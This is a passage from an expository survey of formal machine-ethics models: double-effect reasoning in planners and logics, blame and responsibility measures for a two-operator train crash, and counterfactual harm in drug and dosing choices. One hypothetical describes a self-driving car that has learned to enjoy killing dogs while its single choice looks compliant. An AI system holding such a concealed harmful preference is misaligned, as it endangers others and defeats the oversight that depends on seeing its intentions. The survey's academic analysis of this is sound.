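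Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, saw three pairs of dilemmas. For each pair, they chose the dilemma that was harder to decide, assuming they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Votes for "harder" |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 |

The votes fit the prediction. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38 to 22 split as significant at the 5 per cent level, but an exact two-sided binomial test gives a probability of about 0.052, just above that threshold. The 44 to 16 split is clearly significant. Participants also rated the difficulty of their chosen dilemma on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

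Three dilemmas are too few to support the word "exactly". People may also find the boat easier just because nobody on it can save the biggest man, without comparing any principles. The experiment measured difficulty, not permissibility, and did not include the footbridge, so it does not show whether people's verdicts follow double effect.

### From single acts to plans

Robots usually perform several actions in sequence, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that judging each action separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian robot that did so would never accept a small loss now, even if a large gain later depended on it. They therefore evaluate whole plans, starting from a planning task that lists the initial facts, the available actions, the goal, and events that happen on their own at fixed times, such as the trolley's advance.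 The modeller also gives every action and every fact a moral value.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Checking a plan is |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it has a negative value | polynomial |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping any of its actions would not remove a harm from the final state | co-NP-complete |
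| Asimovian | no alternative plan would avoid any harm in its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has positive value | co-NP-complete |

Polynomial means the work grows manageably with the length of the plan. For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to verify, but every known method may have to search exponentially many candidates to find one. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and here the program may have to consider every plan the robot could have followed, as well as parts of the one it chose. Double effect is therefore probably easier to check than utilitarianism, although it has more conditions.

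The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. It permits no option in either trolley case, because under every option someone dies who would have lived under another. Double effect permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man, both because the modeller has given pushing a value of −1 and because the man's death is a means to saving the five.

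To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes it from the effects of some of the actions and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. It has to try every combination of actions. Suppose someone plans to turn on a lamp and light a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the light from either action alone changes nothing, because the other still illuminates the room. Deleting it from every action works here, but fails if the plan is to press a toggle switch twice. Deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light in the same final state as the original plan, so the program has to delete the effect of only one press to see a difference. If 30 actions in a plan produce the same effect, there are more than a billion combinations.

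This solves the problem of a second sufficient cause only when both causes produce the same fact. In the last section's example, a terror bombing also starts a fire. The deaths and the fire are different facts, so the deaths still count as a side effect.

Another gap is that Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle looks only at final states, so it permits a robot to injure someone if the injury heals before the plan ends. They suggest that a modeller who objects can add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true.

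### Following what actually happened

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, reject the but-for definition of causation. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw his own. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy would have shattered it if she had not thrown.

Their program instead follows the chain of events that took place. It uses the event calculus, a logical notation in which events require certain facts and produce others. An event causes the facts it produces, and a fact causes any event that occurred and required it. The input describes one railway on which the agent can either pull the switch or push the onlooker. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and the onlooker is on a bridge.

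If the agent pushes him onto section 2, the trolley hits him at time 2 and stops. This collision prevents the collision with the five. If the agent pulls the switch instead, the trolley leaves the main track at once, so pulling it prevents the collision with the five. The trolley hits the person on the side track at time 4, but that collision prevents nothing.

The ethical rules are separate from this description. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that then prevents another undesirable event or causes a desirable one. Other rules cover good effects the action prevents and compare the numbers of people affected. The program discards impermissible actions, which leaves only the switch.

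This approach gives a more natural account of the boat case. The man drowns because the crew threw him overboard, whatever would have happened otherwise. Double effect could still permit the act, since the lighter load, not his drowning, saves the others.

The program still needs some counterfactuals, because preventing something means stopping what would otherwise have happened. Berreby and colleagues therefore record which events could lead to which others, whether or not they occurred. They also equate intending an event with using it as a means, so their program cannot distinguish two bombers who carry out the same raid with different aims.

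### A logic with beliefs and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do at a given time. They object to simpler logics because these allow one name for a thing to replace another, and they use a murder to show how this can lead to a contradiction:

1. The agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. The agent does not know that Moe is the killer.
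3. Moe is the owner of the knife.

All three statements can be true together. But if "knows" works like an ordinary predicate, we can use statement 3 to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" in statement 1. The agent then knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts statement 2. Their logic blocks this replacement inside "knows", "intends" and the other operators.

The argument is sound for any program that reasons about what people know or intend, but it does not show that a program without operators for knowledge or intention will contradict itself. Pereira and Saptawijaya's rules do not represent knowledge, and HERA represents each intended consequence as a single true-or-false variable, so there are no names to swap. These systems avoid the contradiction, but they can represent much less of the agent's mind.

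In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley cases, two people are in danger instead of five. The input is about 40 formulas covering the trolley's movement, the people's positions, and the agent's obligation to save the two. The logic uses the agent's belief in this obligation to derive an intention to save them. Each death counts −1, and the net benefit must be more than 0.5. The output is a proof that each condition holds or fails, and each step takes at most about a second.

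To test whether the bad effect is a means, the program removes everything that mentions the people or things involved in it. The switch still saves the two without the man on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley without the man on the bridge, so his death is a means. This is the only condition on which the two cases differ, and it does not use the intention operator.

The operator matters in another of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a dog or a human, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, but nobody could tell which car that is from this one choice. A system must therefore expose its intentions before anyone can check whether it complies, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that complete black boxes cannot be verified.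 Anyone who asked such a system what it intends would have to trust its answer.

They also want the agent to wish that it were not in the dilemma, but leave this condition out of the 2017 program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, express this wish as the agent's desire that the situation were different, plus its belief that it would not perform the act in a different situation. Formalizing that belief requires a definition of counterfactuals. In their system, "if P had been true, Q would have been true" follows if some subset of the accepted statements is consistent with P and, together with P, implies Q.

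That definition is very permissive. Suppose the system includes the statements "there was a storm" and "if there is a storm, there is lightning", and we ask what would have been true without lightning. We can keep only the first statement and conclude that there would still have been a storm, or keep only the second and conclude that there would not. Both counterfactuals count as provable, so a condition that relies on them may be too easy to satisfy.

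### One decision rule with different inputs

All these systems treat double effect as a list of conditions that an action passes or fails. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) instead represents trolley problems as structural causal models with some additions, and treats consequentialist and double-effect theories as applying the same decision rule to different inputs.

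An example with invented numbers shows how consequentialism and double effect can share one rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest moral penalty. A consequentialist counts every death as 1. A double-effect theorist counts a death as 1 if it is a side effect and as 10 if it is a means. Both pull the switch, because 1 is less than 5. On the footbridge, the consequentialist again compares 1 with 5 and pushes, while the double-effect theorist compares 10 with 5 and does not.

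If eleven people were on the track, the double-effect theorist would push too. That fits the secular versions of the doctrine, but the absolute Catholic ban would require an infinite penalty for killing as a means. A designer who adopted this scheme would still need a test for which deaths are means.

### Choices made before the program runs

A common objection to all such systems is that the modeller settles the verdict in advance. Berreby and colleagues raise it against a program Pereira and Saptawijaya published in 2007. Its rules labelled the killing on the footbridge intentional and the killing on the side track unintentional, so the program did not have to derive the difference. The later systems do derive it, but the result can still depend on how the modeller divides up the events.

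Two variations bring this out. In one, the modeller represents the collision on the footbridge line separately from the man's death, as in the last section's example of the loop. In the other, a fire chief sends a firefighter into a burning house. He burns his hands on the way in, then carries two people out. Most people would say that the pusher uses the man as a means and that the firefighter's burns are a side effect. Applying each means test to the two cases gives these results:

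| System | What the test changes or follows | The man's death | The firefighter's burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA | sets the harm to false | side effect | side effect |
| Planning model | deletes the harm from the actions' effects | side effect | side effect |
| Berreby and colleagues | follows what the harmful event causes or prevents | side effect | side effect |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | removes the person harmed | means | means |

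No test gets both cases right. Three of them fail to detect the use of the man's body, because only his death counts as a harm and the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test detects this use, but it gets the firefighter case wrong because it removes the firefighter, without whom there is no rescue. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects.

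The value assigned to an act can matter as much as the choice of variables. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a value of −1, so their planning model forbids the push even if the means test fails to identify the death as a means. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself. If the planning model gave pushing a value of 0 and represented the death separately from the collision, the push would meet every condition of double effect.

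Defenders can reply that this is an advantage of writing a model down. Berreby and colleagues expect programming to force people to state assumptions that a theory leaves implicit, such as the value of pushing. Two research groups disagree about that one number, and a reader can see both the disagreement and what follows from each answer. Berreby and colleagues also use the same description of the railway for both actions, which makes it harder to adjust the facts to suit a preferred verdict.

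The reply works less well for considerations the trolley models omit. None of them has a variable for whether the man on the bridge agreed to be pushed. A critic can find the −1 by reading the model, but has to think of consent on their own.

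## An accident two people could have prevented: blame in causal models and game trees

The double-effect programs each judge a single agent, but many accidents happen because several people fail to act. In an invented example, a landslide has blocked a railway line, and a passenger train is heading for it. Two signal operators, Ada and Ben, can each send a stop command. Ada decides first, and Ben decides after seeing what she did. Neither sends the command, and the train crashes. In the "either" version, one command would have stopped the train. In the "both" version, the train would have stopped only if both operators had sent the command, a rule the railway introduced to prevent false alarms.

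### The but-for test

An act or omission is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the either version, the train would have stopped if Ada had sent the command, and the same is true of Ben, so each omission is a but-for cause. In the both version, suppose Ada had sent the command and Ben had still done nothing. The train would have crashed anyway. The same holds if we change only Ben's choice, so the test blames nobody. (If Ben would have followed Ada's example, her omission is a but-for cause after all. The verdict then depends on a guess about Ben.)

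Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a more permissive definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. A set of events is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the events had been different, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were.
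3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Suzy broke a bottle with a rock while Billy stood ready to throw his own. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In the "both" version of the train case, stopping the train required both Ada and Ben to act, so their two omissions together are a cause, and each omission is "part of a cause".

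An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern scores a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is how many other choices would have to change before that person's choice became a but-for cause. Ada and Ben each get 1 if either could have prevented the accident alone, and 1/2 if preventing it required both. In an 11–0 vote, each voter gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote could decide the result.

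### How much blame?

These definitions ignore what Ada and Ben believed and what sending the command would have cost them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness includes both. It starts from how much likelier the agent thought the bad outcome was under the chosen act a than under an alternative a′:

$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\text{crash if } a) - P(\text{crash if } a')\bigr)$$

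This difference is then reduced if the alternative would have been more costly:

$$\text{blameworthiness of } a \text{ relative to } a' = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

The term c is the expected cost of an act to the agent, including effort, danger and distress. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The agent's overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. The discount accounts for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. People don't usually blame Bob, even though his inaction made the whole difference to Tom's death.

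Suppose sending the command has a cost of 2, because of the delay and paperwork, doing nothing has a cost of 0, and N is 10. The discount factor is then (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If Ada estimates a 0.9 probability that Ben will send the command when it would make a difference, then in the version where either command prevents the crash, she expects a crash with probability 0.1 if she does nothing and 0 if she acts. Her degree of blame for doing nothing is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Ben has seen that Ada did nothing, so he knows that only he can now prevent the crash.

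| | Ada, if she trusts Ben (0.9) | Ada, if she distrusts Ben (0.1) | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either command is enough | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Both are needed | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 |

Trusting Ben reduces Ada's blame when he is her backup and increases it when he is her partner. That seems right, since a partner's reliability is a reason to do one's own part. The lower middle cell is more troubling, because hardly anyone is to blame for the crash if Ada expects Ben to let her down. If she is certain he will, her degree of blame is 0, even if she hopes for a crash. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They reply that nobody can reasonably be certain of such things, so some blame nearly always remains.

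They themselves find the group version of the problem "somewhat disconcerting". If every fisherman in a fishery justifiably expects the others to overfish, each has a very low degree of blame for the collapse of the stocks. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) therefore first assigns blame to the group and then divides it using the Shapley value, which is the average amount each member adds to the group's blame over all the orders in which the group could be assembled. If we ignore costs and assume that Ada and Ben have a degree of blame of 0 separately and 1 as a pair, whoever joins second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. This divides all of the pair's blame between them, but it seems harsh on Ben, whose command was useless by the time he could send it.

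### What Ada intended

The degree of blameworthiness does not depend on intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Under their definition, an agent intended to affect an outcome if some alternative act would have been at least as good for the agent with that outcome fixed as it would be under the chosen act, and if fixing fewer outcomes would not have been enough. This test resembles the later one by Ward and colleagues.

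Suppose a crash is worth −100 to Ada and sending the command is worth −2. In the version where either of them can prevent the crash, she thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that Ben will fail, so doing nothing is worth −1 and acting is worth −2. She does nothing. If the probability of a crash were fixed at 0.01 whatever she did, acting would be worth −3 and she would still do nothing, so she did not intend to affect whether the train crashed. If acting had taken no effort, it would have been worth 0 and she would have acted, so she intended to save herself the trouble.

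The result is different for a saboteur who wants a crash and also dislikes effort. With the crash fixed, doing nothing is still better because it is easier. Sending the command is just as good as doing nothing only when both the crash and the effort are fixed, so the saboteur intended to affect both. For an agent to have intended a particular result, that result must also be the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

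Under this definition, what someone intends depends on which alternatives the modeller compares with his act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. If the modeller compares his act only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save a life. He counts as intending to protect his shoes once the comparison includes the morally better act of saving both people.

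### Responsibility in a tree with several movers

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, assess responsibility without using beliefs about what other people will do. Their trees resemble choice trees, but several agents can make choices, and endpoints are marked as undesired or not instead of being given values. The trees include chance nodes, which have probabilities, and "ambiguity" nodes, which do not. When assessing one person, Heitzig and Hiller treat everyone else's choices as ambiguity, because they hold that other people have free will and that beliefs about what others will do cannot justify a choice.

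They compare five measures of responsibility for an outcome that has occurred:

- Strict causation is 1 for whoever made the outcome certain and 0 for everyone else.
- Guaranteed likelihood is how much a choice raised the lowest probability of the outcome that was still possible.
- Worst-case likelihood is how much a choice raised the lowest probability that the agent could ensure, assuming that everyone else does their worst.
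- Risk is the most that a choice could have raised the probability of the outcome, given anything that others might do.
- Negligence is the risk of the chosen act minus the risk of the least risky act available.

For the train crash, they give these values:

| Measure | Ada, either | Ben, either | Ada, both | Ben, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
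| Worst-case likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two measures blame whoever removed the last chance of stopping the train. In the both version, the third measure excuses Ada and Ben because each can say that the other might have failed anyway, although it gives the pair a value of 1 if we treat them as one agent. Heitzig and Hiller call this kind of excuse "dodging" and design the last two measures to prevent it. These two differ only when every option is risky. In Heitzig and Hiller's example, humanity must decide whether to heat up the Earth without knowing whether global warming or an ice age is coming. The risk measure gives humanity full responsibility whatever it does, and the negligence measure gives it none.

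When Ada trusts Ben, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give her 0.08 in the either version, while the negligence measure gives her 1. She would get 1 even if Ben had stopped the train, since she took the same risk. This strictness is attractive for a safety system with a backup, because the backup is of little use if everyone relies on it. But a train driver who passes a green signal also gets 1, because the signaller might have made a mistake and stopping would have been safer. The negligence measure doesn't account for the drawbacks of stopping at every green signal, or for the driver's good reasons to trust it.

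In a majority vote between a harmful option and an acceptable one, the risk and negligence measures similarly assign full responsibility to everyone who votes for the harmful option, because any single vote might have been decisive. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that none of their measures clearly outperforms the others.

### When nobody could have guaranteed safety

Other researchers use a yes-or-no definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, find these points by working back from the endpoints, much as in folding back. They base the definition on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

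In the either version, Ada and Ben each had such a strategy, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion and regard it as a defect because each person can point to the other. In the both version, Ada could not have guaranteed the train's safety, since Ben might have failed to send his command. Once she had done nothing, Ben could not save the train either. Nobody is responsible, so the case has a responsibility gap.

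The gap remains even if Ben sends his command and Ada does not. Her omission is a but-for cause, because the train would have stopped if she had acted too. But she had no guarantee that Ben would act when she made her choice, so she still isn't responsible under this definition. That is hard to believe, because requiring a guarantee excuses people whenever they depended on somebody else, even if that person did their part.

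A fixed order of decisions can reduce the responsibility gap. In the version where both commands are needed to prevent a crash, neither Ada nor Ben would be responsible for one if they had to choose at the same time. If Ben moves second and sees that Ada has sent her command, he can guarantee safety by sending his, so he is responsible if there is a crash. Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that "give way" signs and similar traffic rules work like this.

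Naumov and Tao prove that, when there are only two possible outcomes and everyone sees all earlier moves, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every path has a point at which one agent could guarantee either outcome. A gap here includes any good outcome for which nobody is responsible. The either version has such a gap when Ada stops the train, because nobody had a strategy that would have guaranteed a crash. Few people would worry about that gap. Every crash in the either version has someone responsible for it, even though not every path has a dictator.

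### Making it happen, and being responsible for the gap

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) adds a second way to be responsible, called seeing to it. An agent sees to an outcome if they could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last possibility of avoiding it. Ada meets these conditions in the version where both people must act to prevent the crash. By doing nothing she guaranteed the crash, so she is responsible for it whatever Ben does. Shi proves that when there are only two agents, the two notions together leave no responsibility gap for outcomes that could have been avoided.

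With three agents, there can be outcomes for which nobody is responsible in either sense. Shi's example comes from Montana, where the governor could free a prisoner only if a board recommended clemency. In 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone, mainly for the sake of a prisoner named Barry Beach. Suppose the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then turned Beach down. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused. The board could not have guaranteed from the start that he would stay in prison, because the bill might have passed. So nobody would be responsible for his remaining in prison. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor freed him in 2015. The railway would face the same problem if a manager could have given Ben sole control of the train but chose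 not to.

Shi solves this by asking who is responsible for the gap itself. In the Montana case, it is the legislature, because passing the bill would have ensured that somebody was responsible for the result. Jiang and Naumov apply the same idea, which they call second-order responsibility, to the simpler definition that leaves out seeing to it. In the version of the train case that requires both commands, Ada has second-order responsibility, because if she had sent her command, Ben would have been responsible for any crash. They prove that if n agents each act once, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than n. Checking whether a given level is enough becomes harder as the level rises. The approach finds the right person here but misdescribes her fault. Passengers' families would complain that Ada failed to help stop the train, and would hardly care that she failed to make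 Ben accountable.

### Negligence and duty

Suppose Ada had received a warning about the landslide but never read it, and thought the chance of an accident was one in a thousand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives her a degree of blameworthiness of at most 0.001. They anticipate the objection that this is too low with two examples: a driver who has been drinking and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. In such cases they would use the probabilities that the person *should* have had. If Ada should have known about the landslide and trusted Ben to do his part, her degree in the "both" version goes back up to 0.72. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), by contrast, uses the agent's own probabilities from before the act.

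The choice between the two corresponds to a distinction in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) between a model of responsibility that requires actual knowledge of the relevant facts and one based on which consequences were reasonably foreseeable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula works with either set of probabilities. But it cannot determine which warnings a signal operator or a doctor has to read, so whoever supplies the probabilities must decide what counts as negligent ignorance.

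Ignorance also complicates responsibility in game trees. Naumov and Tao point out that a man who draws the wrong straw had a winning move but could not know which one it was, so they hold agents responsible only if they knew their strategy. Suppose that in the both version Ada has sent her command, but Ben has not looked at the display that would tell him so. He knows of no strategy that is sure to stop the train, so he is not responsible. Adding a move that lets him look at the display doesn't change this, because before looking he still cannot rule out that Ada did nothing. The modeller could instead draw the tree as if he had looked. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) appeals to the idea that agents should have known the information available to them. Heitzig and Hiller's negligence measure gives Ben 1 even without redrawing the tree, since sending the command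 could only have helped.

None of the measures described here accounts for duty. If Ada were replaced by Clara, a passer-by who finds an emergency telephone that can send the same command, every measure would give Clara the same value as Ada, provided their beliefs and costs were the same. Yet only Ada has the job of stopping trains. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists wrongdoing among the proposed conditions for blame, alongside moral agency, causality, knowledge and freedom. In the UK, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, the tort of negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and resulting harm and loss. Heitzig and Hiller define "negligence" as excess risk, which covers neither the duty nor the harm. Psychological theories of blame also treat duty as important. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a person's social role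 can affect how much others blame them even if they did not directly intend the harm.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge how praiseworthy an act is by comparing it with a default, meaning the standard or expected thing to do. Their degree of blameworthiness doesn't use defaults, but a designer could add them. Ada's default would be to send the command and Clara's would be to walk on, so Clara's degree of blameworthiness for walking on would be 0 and Ada's would stay the same. Someone would have to supply the list of defaults, which is in effect a list of duties.

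Another option is to change what people are responsible for. Jiang and Naumov write the rule that must not be broken as a logical formula. In the version where both commands are needed, the formula is "Ada sends the command and Ben sends the command". A designer could split it into two rules, one for each operator. Each operator could have kept their own rule whatever the other did, so Ada is responsible for her missing command and Ben for his. A railway would discipline them in the same way. But nobody is responsible for the crash itself under the strategy definition.

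## Two drugs with the same survival rate: defining harm by what would have happened

Nobody doubts that the train crash harmed the passengers. When a patient dies after treatment, it is less clear whether the treatment harmed her, because the disease might have killed her anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go without treatment. Doctors can choose between two drugs:

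- **Drug 1** cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die of the disease.
- **Drug 2** cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee.

Eighty per cent of patients survive on either drug, so a decision tree whose only outcomes are survival and death gives both drugs the same value. Richens and colleagues say, without citing evidence, that doctors systematically prefer drug 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

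Their causal model gives each patient three hidden traits, which are independent of one another. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to drug 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to drug 2. The model implies these results for every 100 patients:

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
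| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The third row is the harm, and the second is the benefit.

### The definition

Philosophers call the underlying idea the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. The counterfactual harm, compared with a default action ā, is

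$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

U measures how good the result is for the person affected. For each outcome y* that the default action might have produced, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been and weights it by the probability of y* given what actually happened. If the person would have been worse off, the "max" sets the difference to 0. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

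Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. If a woman takes drug 2 and dies, she must have been allergic. Being allergic is unrelated to being robust, so the chance that she would have lived untreated is 0.5, and the harm is also 0.5. Before treatment, the expected harm of drug 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after taking drug 1 cannot have been robust, so the expected harm of drug 1 is 0.

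Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For drug 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for drug 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts one extra death caused by treatment for each extra death prevented. To make an agent averse to harm, they replace U with

$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

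where λ sets the strength of the aversion. Drug 1 now scores 0.8 and drug 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours drug 1. If drug 1 were unavailable, the agent would compare drug 2 with no treatment, which scores 0.5. With λ above 3 it would leave patients untreated, although 30 more in every 100 would survive with the drug.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade. Once its risk aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because it penalises ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse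 assistant never cancels, since the clever trade always leaves Alice better off. But it makes that trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, even at a seemingly cautious λ = 10, it multiplies her investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

### Why actual outcomes are not enough

Most machine learning systems maximise the average of a score that depends on the action and its actual outcome. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective, and argue that no such objective can reliably avoid harm. A second population, invented for this report, illustrates the argument. In population A, the drugs have the effects shown in the table. In population B, of every 100 patients, drug 1 kills 10 who would have lived and saves 40 who would have died, while drug 2 kills only people whom the disease would have killed anyway. In both populations, 50 per cent of patients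 survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with either drug.

1. A factual objective depends only on how often each outcome follows each action.
2. These frequencies are the same in A and B, so the objective ranks the drugs in the same way in both.
3. Drug 1 does less harm in A, and drug 2 does less harm in B.
4. An objective that prefers drug 1 therefore chooses needless harm in B, and one that prefers drug 2 does so in A. An indifferent objective permits it in both.

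A programmer might try to build in harm aversion by scoring a death after drug 2 as worse than a death after drug 1. This gives the right choice in A and the wrong one in B. Retraining the system in B wouldn't help, because the survival rates it learns from are the same.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when there is a default action and at least two others, and the best result of each action is better for the user than the worst result of any other. For every factual objective, some change in conditions will then lead it to select or permit a "strictly harmful" action, one that does more harm than an alternative and is no better on average.

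Their abstract says standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The theorem shows that such a shift exists, but not that it is likely. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for a system that maximises the patient's own expected utility. By definition, a strictly harmful action has an alternative that is at least as good on average, so this system can choose the harmful action only when the two tie.

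An agent with the harm-averse objective never chooses a strictly harmful action, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the correct causal model. Even a perfect randomised trial would give the same survival rates in populations A and B, so it could not show which model applies. An agent that used the model for A in population B would choose drug 1 and cause the same needless deaths as an agent with the factual objective. Avoiding those deaths therefore requires causal knowledge beyond such trials as well as a different objective.

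### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to randomised trial data, to predict how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default is a dose of zero, and utility is the reduction in symptoms. So "harm" means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, and it does not include side effects.

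Maximising the average improvement gives a dose of 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in improvement cost a lot of harm:

| Compared with the 19.3 mg dose | Loss of average improvement | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower dose | 0.2% | 50% |
| Lower dose | 2% | 90% |

The harm was small to begin with, despite the striking percentages. Putting the paper's parameters into its formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. That is why even a λ of 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg. The harm estimate assumes that the model's random variation describes how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trial results alone cannot establish.

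The experiment is good evidence that the method works with a realistic model and can find a less harmful dose with little loss of benefit. It does not show that patients on 17.3 mg fare better, because nobody treated patients with the doses the method recommended.

### Someone else would have done it

Drug 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients through an allergic reaction, but the definition counts only 10 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other 10 anyway. This is the problem of preemption, in which one cause brings about a result before another can.

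Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a robbery. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later, so Bob is no worse off than he would have been. Yet Alice clearly harmed him. They reply that the question is about the *direct* harm, which is found by keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve didn't rob Bob, so without Alice's theft he would still have his clubs. They call this path-specific harm because it ignores the path from Alice's action through Eve's. One could treat the 10 patients the same way, but the model would need separate variables for the allergic reaction and the disease.

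The difficulty is knowing when to ignore a path. Two further cases have identical equations:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob. This stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing $2.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

In both cases, Bob gets the middle of three results. He would have got the worst if Alice had done nothing and the best if neither woman had acted. Direct harm is 1 and total harm is 0 in each case. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and Richens and colleagues accept the view that the shooter did not. They therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture.

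This gives the expected verdicts, but the equations are the same, so no program could choose between the two measures from the equations alone. The choice depends on Alice's purpose, which would have to be represented separately, as in the double-effect cases. Richens and colleagues answer that "Did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that both measures correctly answer different questions. That is plausible, but a robot deciding whether to shoot would still need a way to determine which question matters.

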